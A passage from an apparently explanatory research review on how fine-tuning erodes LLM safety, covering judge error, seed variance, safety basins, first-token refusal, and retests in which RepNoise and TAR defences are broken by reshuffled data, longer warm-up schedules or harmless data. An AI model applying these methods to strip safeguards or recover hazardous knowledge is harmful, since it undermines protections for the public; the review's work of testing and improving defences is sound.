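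The number of requests can also overstate how much information a test provides. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, and a model that fulfils one request for insults may well fulfil the other nine. For conclusions about kinds of harm outside the 44 categories, those ten requests therefore provide less information than ten independent ones would. On some ability tests with related questions, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error up to three times as large.

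### Errors in the judge

Collecting more responses doesn't necessarily average out errors in judging. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses. The judges' measured success rates differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's overall finding still holds, because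 it also rests on larger internal tests.

A judge can favour one side of a comparison because of something as superficial as writing style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a new response style raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose two models each fulfil 60% of harmful requests, but the judge's miss rate is 24 points higher for one of them. Their measured rates will differ by 0.60 × 24, or about 14 points, even though the models are equally harmful. Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca also changes a model's style, so even a comparison of one model before and after training can have this error.

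It is hard to say how often this happens in fine-tuning experiments, because a judge's reliability depends on the material it is judging. *SORRY-Bench* reports that its judge agrees well with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But on the unusual responses that attacks produce, a human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better than chance on average. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on kinds of harm that call for fine distinctions. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check a sample of verdicts by hand, for instance 100.

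### How far the seed moves the result

The nine-point range gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs. If results are normally distributed, the range of five values is on average 2.33 standard deviations, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

That estimate of 4 points is uncertain, since five values are also compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from about 2 to 11 points. It is probably also too high, because Fraser and colleagues singled out the most extreme case. There were twenty sets of five runs at temperature 0.7, one for each of four pairings at each of five epochs. If the true standard deviation were 2.3 points, one set in twenty would still have a range of nine points or more. The sets are not independent, since later checkpoints continue from earlier ones, but a typical standard deviation between 2 and 4 points fits the evidence better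 than 4.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide a check from a much larger experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models with one billion weights, pretrained on 25 datasets with three runs per dataset, and gave each the same safety training under two seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model responded 20 times to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a refusal, so randomness in the responses hardly affected the averages. The pretraining dataset explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%, all with wide margins of error. A model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.4 points. Splitting the variance behind that figure between the pretraining run and the safety-training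 seed in the same proportions gives about 2 points for the seed, at the lower end of the range from Fraser and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because Chang and colleagues studied how models acquire safeguards, not how they lose them.

The variation between seeds can't be inferred from the size of the test set. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of text classification, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 points when the model trained on a fifth of the data, above the binomial standard error of 1.2. When the model trained on half the data, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, below the binomial standard error of 1.1. Each standard deviation comes from only two seeds. With all the data, the results from four seeds were within about a tenth of a point of each other.

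The results may not be normally distributed either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a model's accuracy after three LoRA runs that differed only in the seed. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. An average would hide this kind of pattern, including when a defence works under most seeds but fails under one.

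Another team that repeats a configuration from its published description may introduce further differences without noticing. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in five reasonable versions, which differed in chat template, token filtering and arithmetic precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests. When they left out the system message, the success rate fell to 47%.

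The usual error bar is therefore too narrow. A single run's rate of 77% has a margin of about 4 points either way, based on the requests alone. To describe the configuration and not just one checkpoint, the margin must also cover variation between seeds. With a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, and the coin-toss model above for the choice of requests, the margin grows to about 8 points. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, it is between 5 and 6. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found a shortfall of similar size in language-model evaluations generally, with reported standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

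### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one defence leaves a model safer than another, and trains several models with each. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% power), with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference, the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning each side of the comparison, is approximately:

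n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² ≈ 15.7 × s²/d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With s = 4 points and d = 5 points, the formula gives about ten runs per arm. A standard t-test needs one or two more, because the researcher has to estimate s from the same few runs. The requirement changes quickly with both quantities:

| True difference | Runs per arm if s = 4 points | Runs per arm if s = 2 points |
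|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 1 |
| 5 points | 10 | 3 |
| 3 points | 28 | 7 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 |

More test requests can't replace these runs, since they only make the measurement of each checkpoint more precise.

With one run per arm, a researcher can show that one checkpoint is safer than another on requests of the kind tested, which is enough for a company choosing which of two trained models to release. Showing that one defence or dataset is safer than another takes more runs, because that claim is about models nobody has trained yet. If s is 4 points, two single runs must differ by about 11 points before the seed becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true difference were 5 points, the runs would differ by that much only about 14% of the time, and the safer method would look worse about 19% of the time. The researcher also can't estimate s from one run per arm and has to take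 an estimate from elsewhere.

Chang and colleagues measured how often comparing single models puts two pretraining datasets in the wrong order. They compared one model from each dataset, then checked the order against the average of all six models per dataset. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons. Both the pretraining run and the safety-training seed contributed to these errors, and fine-tuning one downloaded model with new seeds would not reveal the variation from pretraining.

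In the single runs of Llama-2-7b-Chat, the harm from Alpaca and the effect of the higher learning rate are each about 16 points or more, well above the 11-point standard. The effect of the smallest batch size barely exceeds the standard at the higher learning rate (12.2 points) and falls below it at the lower one (7.5). The 4-point gap between Alpaca and Dolly was already within the margin of error, and two runs on the same dataset would differ by that much about half the time. These conclusions rely on a value of s from another model with a much higher harmfulness rate, and only repeated runs of Llama-2 itself could confirm them.

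## Why does safety depend so strongly on how the model is trained?

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate of Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca. Researchers have proposed explanations for this sensitivity based on how far training moves the weights, how noisy the updates are, how much a refusal depends on its opening words, and what the training data contain. These explanations overlap, and few experiments separate them.

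### How far the weights move

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights w₀ and adds many small steps. If every step has length a and they all point the same way, T steps move the weights a distance aT. If the directions are unrelated, the steps partly cancel and the distance is about a√T. With AdamW, the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the distance, while doubling the number of steps increases it by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.

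Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured what happens to safety as the weights move away from w₀. They took Llama-2-7b-Chat and three other open chat models, picked a random direction d, and computed:

f(α) = S(w₀ + α·d)

S is the harmfulness rate, measured here on 80 AdvBench requests and scored with a phrase list, and α sets the distance from w₀. The team scaled d so that α = 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of the length of its weights. The models stayed as safe as the originals close to w₀, but beyond a certain distance the harmfulness rate rose sharply, almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it formally as the set of shifts, within fixed limits, for which S stays below a chosen threshold.

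Models past the edge could still write fluently. At α = −0.25, Llama solved a word problem about a company's spending and also began a guide to creating computer viruses. Its text became incoherent only when α went beyond about 0.4 in either direction.

The team then tracked real fine-tuning by training Llama on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and plotting the checkpoint from each epoch on a map of the basin. Each epoch moved the model further from w₀, until it was outside the basin. Its harmfulness rate on all 520 AdvBench requests reached 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, the rate stayed at about 0.2%.

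### What an edge does to an experiment

A toy model shows why a small change of setting can matter so much near an edge. Let D be the distance from the original weights, with the edge at D = 1, and let the harmfulness rate be:

h(D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D − 1)/0.05))

Suppose that distance is proportional to the learning rate, and that three researchers each raise theirs by 20%:

| Distance before | Rate before | Distance after | Rate after |
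|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 1.08 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1.8 | 100% |

Only the researcher near the edge sees the learning rate have an effect. The other two could honestly report that it makes no difference, even though one model looks robust and the other looks defenceless. Likewise, a seed that changes the distance by 2% moves the measured rate by about 10 points at the edge and not at all elsewhere.

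Real benign fine-tuning seems to change safety more gradually than the toy model predicts. On Alpaca, a learning rate 2.5 times higher took Llama from 16.1% to 34.2%, whereas the toy model would have gone almost from one extreme to the other. One likely reason is that each request has its own threshold at which the model stops refusing. The model may keep refusing a blunt request for a bomb recipe long after it has started to answer a borderline question about tax, so the average over hundreds of requests changes gradually even if the response to each one changes abruptly.

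### Distance in which direction?

The cleanest evidence that safety depends on distance from the original weights, w₀, comes from Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They mixed the original weights back into a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat. An even mixture lies halfway along the straight line between the two models, and nothing else about the training has changed. The harmfulness rate fell as the original's share grew, apparently to below 3% at an even mixture, while general usefulness stayed about the same. Across their fine-tuned models, the harmfulness rate also rose with distance from w₀.

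The effect of a weight change on safety depends heavily on its direction. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to Llama's weights and found that safety disappeared at a standard deviation of about 0.004 per weight. Over seven billion weights, noise of that size has a total length of 0.004 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 335. The distance scale on their plot of fine-tuned models goes up to only about 6. If that is ordinary Euclidean distance, fine-tuning damages safety after moving the weights less than a fiftieth as far as the random noise did.

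In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights in different directions. Random directions gave a wide basin, a region where performance stays stable. In the most damaging direction they could find, performance collapsed very close to the original weights. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes, depending on the data. To compare them, the researchers rescaled the direction of each fine-tuned model to the same length as the random ones and tested points along it. The direction of an official Qwen update gave much the same result as a random one, while one epoch on Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper basin. Safety collapsed along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, but maths, coding and general knowledge survived.

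They also proved a lower bound on what any fine-tuning can do. Let p be the average share of safe responses when noise of standard deviation σ is added to the original weights. After fine-tuning has moved the weights by a distance Δ, the share under the same noise is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen they established p ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003, so the guaranteed share drops to 50% once Δ reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. The bound is far too cautious for fine-tuning of the usual size because it holds for every direction, including the worst. A wide basin in random directions gives little assurance about the direction in which a particular dataset pushes the model.

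It is also unclear whether the basin is specific to safety. Peng and colleagues found that scores on three academic subjects changed gradually as they moved Llama's weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding. The safety basin was as wide as the general knowledge basin in their Llama and Qwen models, but much narrower in Mistral. The system prompt also affects where the basin's edge lies. Peng and colleagues averaged the safety margin (100 minus the harmfulness rate) over random shifts of the weights. For one version of Mistral, this average fell from 74 to 21 when they removed the system prompt.

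### Noise in the updates

Kim and colleagues think that small batches and high learning rates push a model out of its basin because they make training unstable. The basic statistics are simple. Let g be the gradient averaged over the whole dataset, and let s² be the average squared distance between one example's gradient and g. A batch of n randomly chosen examples gives an estimate ĝ, whose average squared error is:

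E‖ĝ − g‖² = s²/n

The step multiplies ĝ by the learning rate η, so the random part of each step has a typical length of ηs/√n. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 makes it √8, or about 2.8, times as long. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ makes it 2.5 times as long. Together, the two changes make it about seven times as long, though these figures are only a guide with AdamW.

In most experiments, it is hard to tell whether a rise in harmfulness comes from noise in the updates or from systematic movement of the weights. With batch size n, E passes through N examples take EN/n steps. The random parts of the updates add up to about ηs√(EN)/n, where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of a single example's gradient. The systematic part adds up to ηEN‖g‖/n if the average gradient g stays roughly constant. Both are proportional to η/n, so a smaller batch increases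 both by the same factor when the learning rate and number of epochs are fixed.

Kim and colleagues tried batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256 on Llama-2-7b-Chat and found less harm with larger batches. They gave the slower runs extra epochs, up to five, but five epochs at batch size 256 still take fewer than a third as many steps as one epoch at 16. The reduction in harm could therefore come from fewer steps or from less noisy gradients. They report the same benefit from gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking a step, but this amounts to using a larger batch and so has the same ambiguity. An experiment that varied the batch size while holding the number of steps fixed would isolate the effect of noise.

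Neither explanation accounts for the two Alpaca runs in which 390 steps at the higher learning rate did more damage than 3,125 at the lower one. The longer run should have moved the weights further, by a factor of 3.2 if the steps all point in the same direction and 1.1 if their directions are unrelated. Its noise per step was also about 13% higher. Large steps seem to do damage that these simple measures of total distance and noise don't capture.

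### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model fulfilled 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

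The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the opening token h₁. The second factor may stay close to 1, in which case anything that makes h₁ likely again also makes the whole answer likely again. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat and base models' token probabilities on harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7b-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

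The chat model gives very low probability to the first few answer tokens in a harmful training example, so the loss there is high and the gradients are large. This could explain why fine-tuning undoes refusal so quickly. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The token probabilities shifted most at the start of the answer.

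The basin's steep edge may come partly from turning a smooth change in probability into a yes-or-no result. Suppose the model chooses between a refusing and a complying first word, and m is the refusing word's score inside the model minus the complying word's. At temperature 1, the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so if training lowers m smoothly from 2 to −2, refusals fall from 88% to 12%. At temperature 0, the model always refuses while m is above zero and never refuses once m is below it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that basins appear mainly when they score answers as pass or fail. When they measured the probabilities of the answers instead, the landscape was smooth. They don't think the threshold explains everything, since inside the basin a model's sentences often changed while its final answer stayed right. Still, an experiment that reports only a harmfulness rate can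 miss damage that builds up before the rate changes.

To test the idea directly, Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not drift far from the original model's. They repeated each experiment three times. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the average harmfulness rates were:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
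|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protected models learned to write summaries and database queries almost as well as the unprotected models, but were less accurate in mathematics (37.4% against 41.7%). The result fits the argument about first tokens. Distance from w₀ could still be the explanation, because the protection also suppresses the largest gradients and so may have kept the weights closer to w₀.

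How far into an answer a model keeps suppressing harmful content depends on how the developer trained it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of safety training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. A model can also recognise harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through answers and examined the model's internal state there. The later the marker appeared in a harmful answer, the more clearly the state indicated that the content was harmful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the network without erasing it. If so, a high harmfulness rate may show only that the model no longer tends to open with a refusal.

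### The role of the data

After one small step on a training task, the loss on safety examples changes by approximately:

ΔL_safety ≈ −η (g_safety · g_task)

The safety examples and the task examples each produce a gradient. Training on the task improves safety when the two gradients point in similar directions (a positive dot product) and worsens it when they conflict, and the size of the change is proportional to the learning rate. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients tend to conflict during fine-tuning. On this account, the data determine whether a step helps or harms safety and the learning rate determines by how much, which would explain why Guan and colleagues saw a higher rate make a damaged model safer when the new data were clinical questions.

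Fraser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of the training process. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, had their small Llama model write new answers, and trained the same model on those answers with five seeds. The harmfulness rate was far lower than after training on the datasets' own answers. After one epoch on the self-written Dolly answers, the model was safer than the original, though it became slightly less safe with more training. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content or formatting causes most of the damage, and that the mechanics of fine-tuning contribute little.

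The experiment changes more than the content, however. If a model's answers y are random samples from its own distribution, the average gradient at the start of training is exactly zero:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Training on its own answers therefore gives the model almost no consistent direction, and the weights probably stay closer to w₀. (The identity is only approximate if the answers were sampled at a lower temperature.) So the result supports the distance explanation as much as the data explanation. It is also some evidence against the noise explanation, because the gradients of single examples cancel only on average and each batch still moves the weights randomly, yet five epochs of this did little harm. However, the learning rate was mild for LoRA.

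If this Llama was actually a base model, the gap could also arise because Dolly's answers taught it to follow instructions and the model's own answers did not.

### Is the damage mostly poor optimisation?

Kim and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety largely because researchers choose poor settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, then checked the answers to 520 AdvBench requests against a phrase list. GPT-4o graded usefulness from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Switching from their default settings to the best ones cut the harmfulness rate from 15.96% to 4.62% and slightly raised the MT-Bench score. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca instead, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08% and usefulness dropped a little.

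They also propose averaging the weights over the course of training. After each step, the average w̄ₜ takes in the newest weights wₜ:

w̄ₜ = μ·w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)·wₜ

The constant μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old average survives each step. The averaged model is the one they test. For Dolly, the three approaches compare as follows:

| | Default settings | Best settings | Averaged weights |
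|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate, AdvBench | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
| Harmfulness rate, WildJailbreak | 57.50% | 48.85% | 37.25% |
| Usefulness, MT-Bench | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| Score on harmless but tricky requests | 80.48 | 74.76 | 80.00 |

The better settings helped much less on WildJailbreak, which consists of disguised harmful requests, than on AdvBench. They also lowered the score in the last row by almost six points. Qwen and Phi models with about three billion weights had similar drops of between five and nine points. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse requests in general.

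The headline improvement also depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues cite 16% from earlier work, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues obtained that figure (16.1%) with a GPT-4 judge and a different set of requests. When tested with a phrase list on AdvBench, the earlier Alpaca model scored 5.2%, lower than the 8.08% of Kim and colleagues' best Alpaca model. The earlier run used a batch size of 128, while Kim and colleagues' default was 8 on each of two GPUs. Unless the phrase lists or prompts explain the gap, the tuning mostly corrected for unusually harsh baseline settings. The improvement is therefore good evidence that settings matter, but weaker evidence that earlier researchers chose them badly.

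Chance may also have contributed. The 11.3-point fall on Dolly barely exceeds the 11-point standard for comparing two single runs, and the better model was chosen as the best of a sweep, which tends to make its result look better than it is. But the three model families agree, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The published formula doesn't explain why the averaging works. Under this formula, the original weights make up μᵗ of the average after t steps. At μ = 0.25, one of the values the paper reports, that is less than one millionth after ten steps, and the newest weights make up 75%, so the average should hardly differ from the ordinary fine-tuned model. If each new step started from the averaged weights instead, the method would amount to lowering the learning rate by 25%, which also seems too little to cut harmfulness from 16% to 2.7%. The paper gives μ as 0.1 in one place and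 0.25 in another for what looks like the same result. The improvement may well be real, and the code may do something different from the formula.

The same paper has the strongest evidence for the role of data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on samples of ORCA, a collection of instructions with detailed answers, cut to about the same sizes as Dolly and Alpaca. The harmfulness rates were 0% and 0.19%, with usefulness at least as good. Changing the dataset removed more of the damage than tuning the settings did. ORCA's similarity to a public safety dataset was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the team considers too low to fully explain the low harmfulness rates.

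In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that fine-tuning for ability inherently reduces safety, by an amount that depends partly on how similar the data are to the original safety data. Kim and colleagues take the opposite view, but the two positions can be partly reconciled. If the harm from each step is roughly the learning rate times the conflict between the gradients, gentler settings reduce it and more compatible data can remove it. Some damage remained even in the best Dolly run, which fulfilled 24 of the 520 AdvBench requests, whereas Peng and colleagues had measured one (0.19%) for the original Llama.

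These findings apply to people who want to keep the safeguards. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can fix the learning rate, or protect the first tokens, for all its customers. Gentle settings can reduce harmfulness even when the data is hostile. Kim and colleagues used them to lower the harmfulness rate on the ten persona examples from 45.77% to 0%. But someone who has downloaded the weights controls the settings, and an adversary has no reason to choose gentle ones. An adversary wouldn't need extreme settings either, since the run that passed 87% in six steps used the same learning rate as the official recipe for benign data.

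## Can a defence look durable only because of the settings it was tested under?

Attackers choose their own settings, so a durable defence has to work under settings its makers never tried. Two defences from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, seemed close to meeting that standard. In a December 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues reran the makers' own tests with small changes, such as reordering the training examples. Both defences failed, in some runs almost completely.

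### How the two defences work

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues developed RepNoise, short for representation noising. It targets the model's representations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the method trains a chat model to minimise:

L = L_retain − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

L_retain is the ordinary loss on harmless data, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. The minus sign before L_harmful makes harmful answers less probable. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful examples are from random noise, so lowering it scrambles them. The constants α and β set how much each term counts. The defence is meant to leave nothing useful for later fine-tuning to build on. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model with this defence still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000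 harmful examples.

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main version tries to keep hazardous knowledge out of an attacker's reach. The first stage resembles RepNoise and pushes the representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes the current weights θ for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back, then adjusts θ so that the same attack would work less well. The quantity it minimises is:

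λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, E is the average over different attacks, and the two λs set how much each term counts. L_TR is low when the attacked model gives all possible next tokens similar probabilities, which amounts to random guessing. Tracing the effect of θ through all 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

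Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They reported resistance to 28 adversaries and to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Each "adversary" was a fine-tuning configuration, not an opponent who adapts to the defence. For biosecurity, 20 of the 28 used the same dataset and differed only in settings such as the learning rate, optimiser and batch size.

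### Five runs instead of one

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with its published checkpoint, code, hyperparameters, datasets and judge. They changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them with five different seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high for harmfulness as Llama-2-7b-Chat without any defence.

The original test could not have revealed this because it had no randomness. Its code did not shuffle the data, and the model answered at temperature 0, so Rosati and colleagues would have got the same number however many times they repeated it. That number was correct in the sense that Qi and colleagues reproduced it with shuffling off, and it lay within the range of their five shuffled runs.

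The retest of TAR gave a similar result. It used the official code and three attacks from the original paper, all on biosecurity. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on WMDP, which is what random guessing would score. In the original paper, two of the attacks did not raise accuracy and the third raised it to about 45%. The retest ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, compared with 71% for the same Llama-3 model before TAR.

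These are the best results out of five, so they don't show that the defences do nothing on average. But an adversary needs only one successful run. If an attack succeeds with 30% of seeds, a researcher who runs it once has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while an adversary who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

### The attack code

Qi and colleagues then repeated the RepNoise attacks with the same data and hyperparameters, but used the standard training program from Hugging Face, a company whose software many researchers use. The attacks became more consistent, and the defended model ended up as harmful as the undefended one.

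Part of the reason may be a mistake in the original code. It computed the loss on every token in an example, including the user's question and the padding, which is filler added to make all the examples in a batch the same length. Each update therefore partly trained the model to reproduce filler. The new code computed the loss only on the answers. A defence can easily look strong when the attack trains the model on the wrong tokens.

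The paper's main text presents the training program as the only difference between the two sets of runs, but according to its appendix, the new code also sampled the model's answers at random, while the original always took the most likely token. This could explain some of the change, though random sampling alone seems unlikely to make a sound defence look absent.

In the appendix, Qi and colleagues also report that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack, since both used those questions in training. They therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a separate test set of 699 questions, with no overlap, and RepNoise still made no significant difference.

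### A gentler start

Changing the learning-rate schedule was enough to overcome TAR. One of the original attacks, which used a short warm-up and then a constant rate, gave erratic results and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and let the rate decline afterwards, but kept the same data, peak learning rate, batch size, optimiser and number of steps. The new attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge and took about the same amount of computation.

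Plots of the training loss point to a likely explanation. In the original attack, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The longer warm-up kept the first steps small, and the loss then fell smoothly. So TAR's measured durability may have depended on the original attack taking first steps that were too large.

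Tamirisa and colleagues had run into a similar problem while designing TAR. When they trained the model simply to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps and left the later steps unprotected. They switched to the objective described above, which kept the loss high throughout the simulated attacks. The plots by Qi and colleagues suggest that some of the same weakness remained.

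This also affects how to interpret a low WMDP score after a failed attack. In one 1,000-step attack that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted, the loss never dropped below 7. At a loss of 7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in a thousand (e⁻⁷), so the attack had left it barely able to predict text of that kind. They acknowledge that when TAR keeps accuracy low on hazardous subjects after an attack, it is low on harmless ones too. The defence still succeeds in that case, because the attacker gets a useless model, but only until someone finds a schedule that avoids the damage.

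### An average that hid the best attack

The original paper had already reported that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke TAR, while full fine-tuning with the same hyperparameters was much less effective. Qi and colleagues confirmed this and point out that only two of the 28 adversaries used LoRA. The original paper's main results are averages over all 28.

For example, if 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 65%, the average is only 30.6%. Adding more failed attacks would lower the average further without making the model safer.

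### Harmless data that restores what the defence removed

Rosati and colleagues wrote that RepNoise works by removing information about harmful representations, and the TAR paper describes its first stage in terms of unlearning. Qi and colleagues tested these claims by fine-tuning the defended models on data that did not contain the supposedly missing information, since such training can't restore the information if a model has really lost it.

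RepNoise was tested by fine-tuning on two sets of 100 examples, neither of which contained a harmful question. One set taught the model the obedient persona from the 2023 experiments. The other consisted of ordinary Alpaca instructions that an earlier study had picked out because they damage safety. In five runs on each set, the model regained much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

To test TAR, they trained the model on the retain set, which is text the model is supposed to still handle after the defence is applied. They used the gentler schedule again and changed only the dataset. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely returned, whether they ran the official code or their own.

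I would separate two claims here.

The results are strong evidence that both models still contained the harmful information. They are weaker evidence against RepNoise's durability as Rosati and colleagues defined it, because they had warned that the method might work only against data similar to its training data.

### The wording of the test

TAR's first public checkpoint, v1, failed one test without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP evaluation gives the model a bare question and takes the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as its answer. v1 scored 24.0% this way, as if the knowledge were gone. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's chat template, the usual format for user messages. The model tended to answer these in sentences, so GPT-4o or human readers identified the option each answer chose. Accuracy was consistently above 45%, even with every unclear answer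 counted as wrong.

An even smaller change made a large difference. Language models often receive a special marker at the start of a text, which the standard test leaves out. The next table gives the accuracy on the biosecurity questions with and without the marker and the chat template, using the letter method each time. TAR v2 is a second checkpoint that the makers released later:

| Prompt | Llama-3 without TAR | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
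|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

With 1,273 questions, the standard error near 25% is 1.2 points, so the rise from 24.0% to 39.8% is far too large to be chance. The first column shows a flaw in the scoring method, because the undefended model loses about 20 points when both additions are present even though its knowledge of biology is unchanged. A low score can therefore mean that the model no longer puts its answer in the position that is scored.

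TAR v2 stayed near 25% with every prompt. Its developers had found that v1's data for preserving ordinary abilities contained a lot of biology, including material the model was supposed to forget. They removed it and retrained the model.

### Damage that the first tests missed

The cleaner data solved that problem, but v2 could no longer handle ordinary biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with strings of unrelated words and code. They measured fluency by how improbable the answers were according to GPT-2, an older language model. The undefended model scored 3.8, v1 5.0 and v2 16.4, where higher is worse.

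Other abilities suffered as well, and so did a different safeguard:

| Test | Llama-3 without TAR | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmfulness rate, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmfulness rate, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

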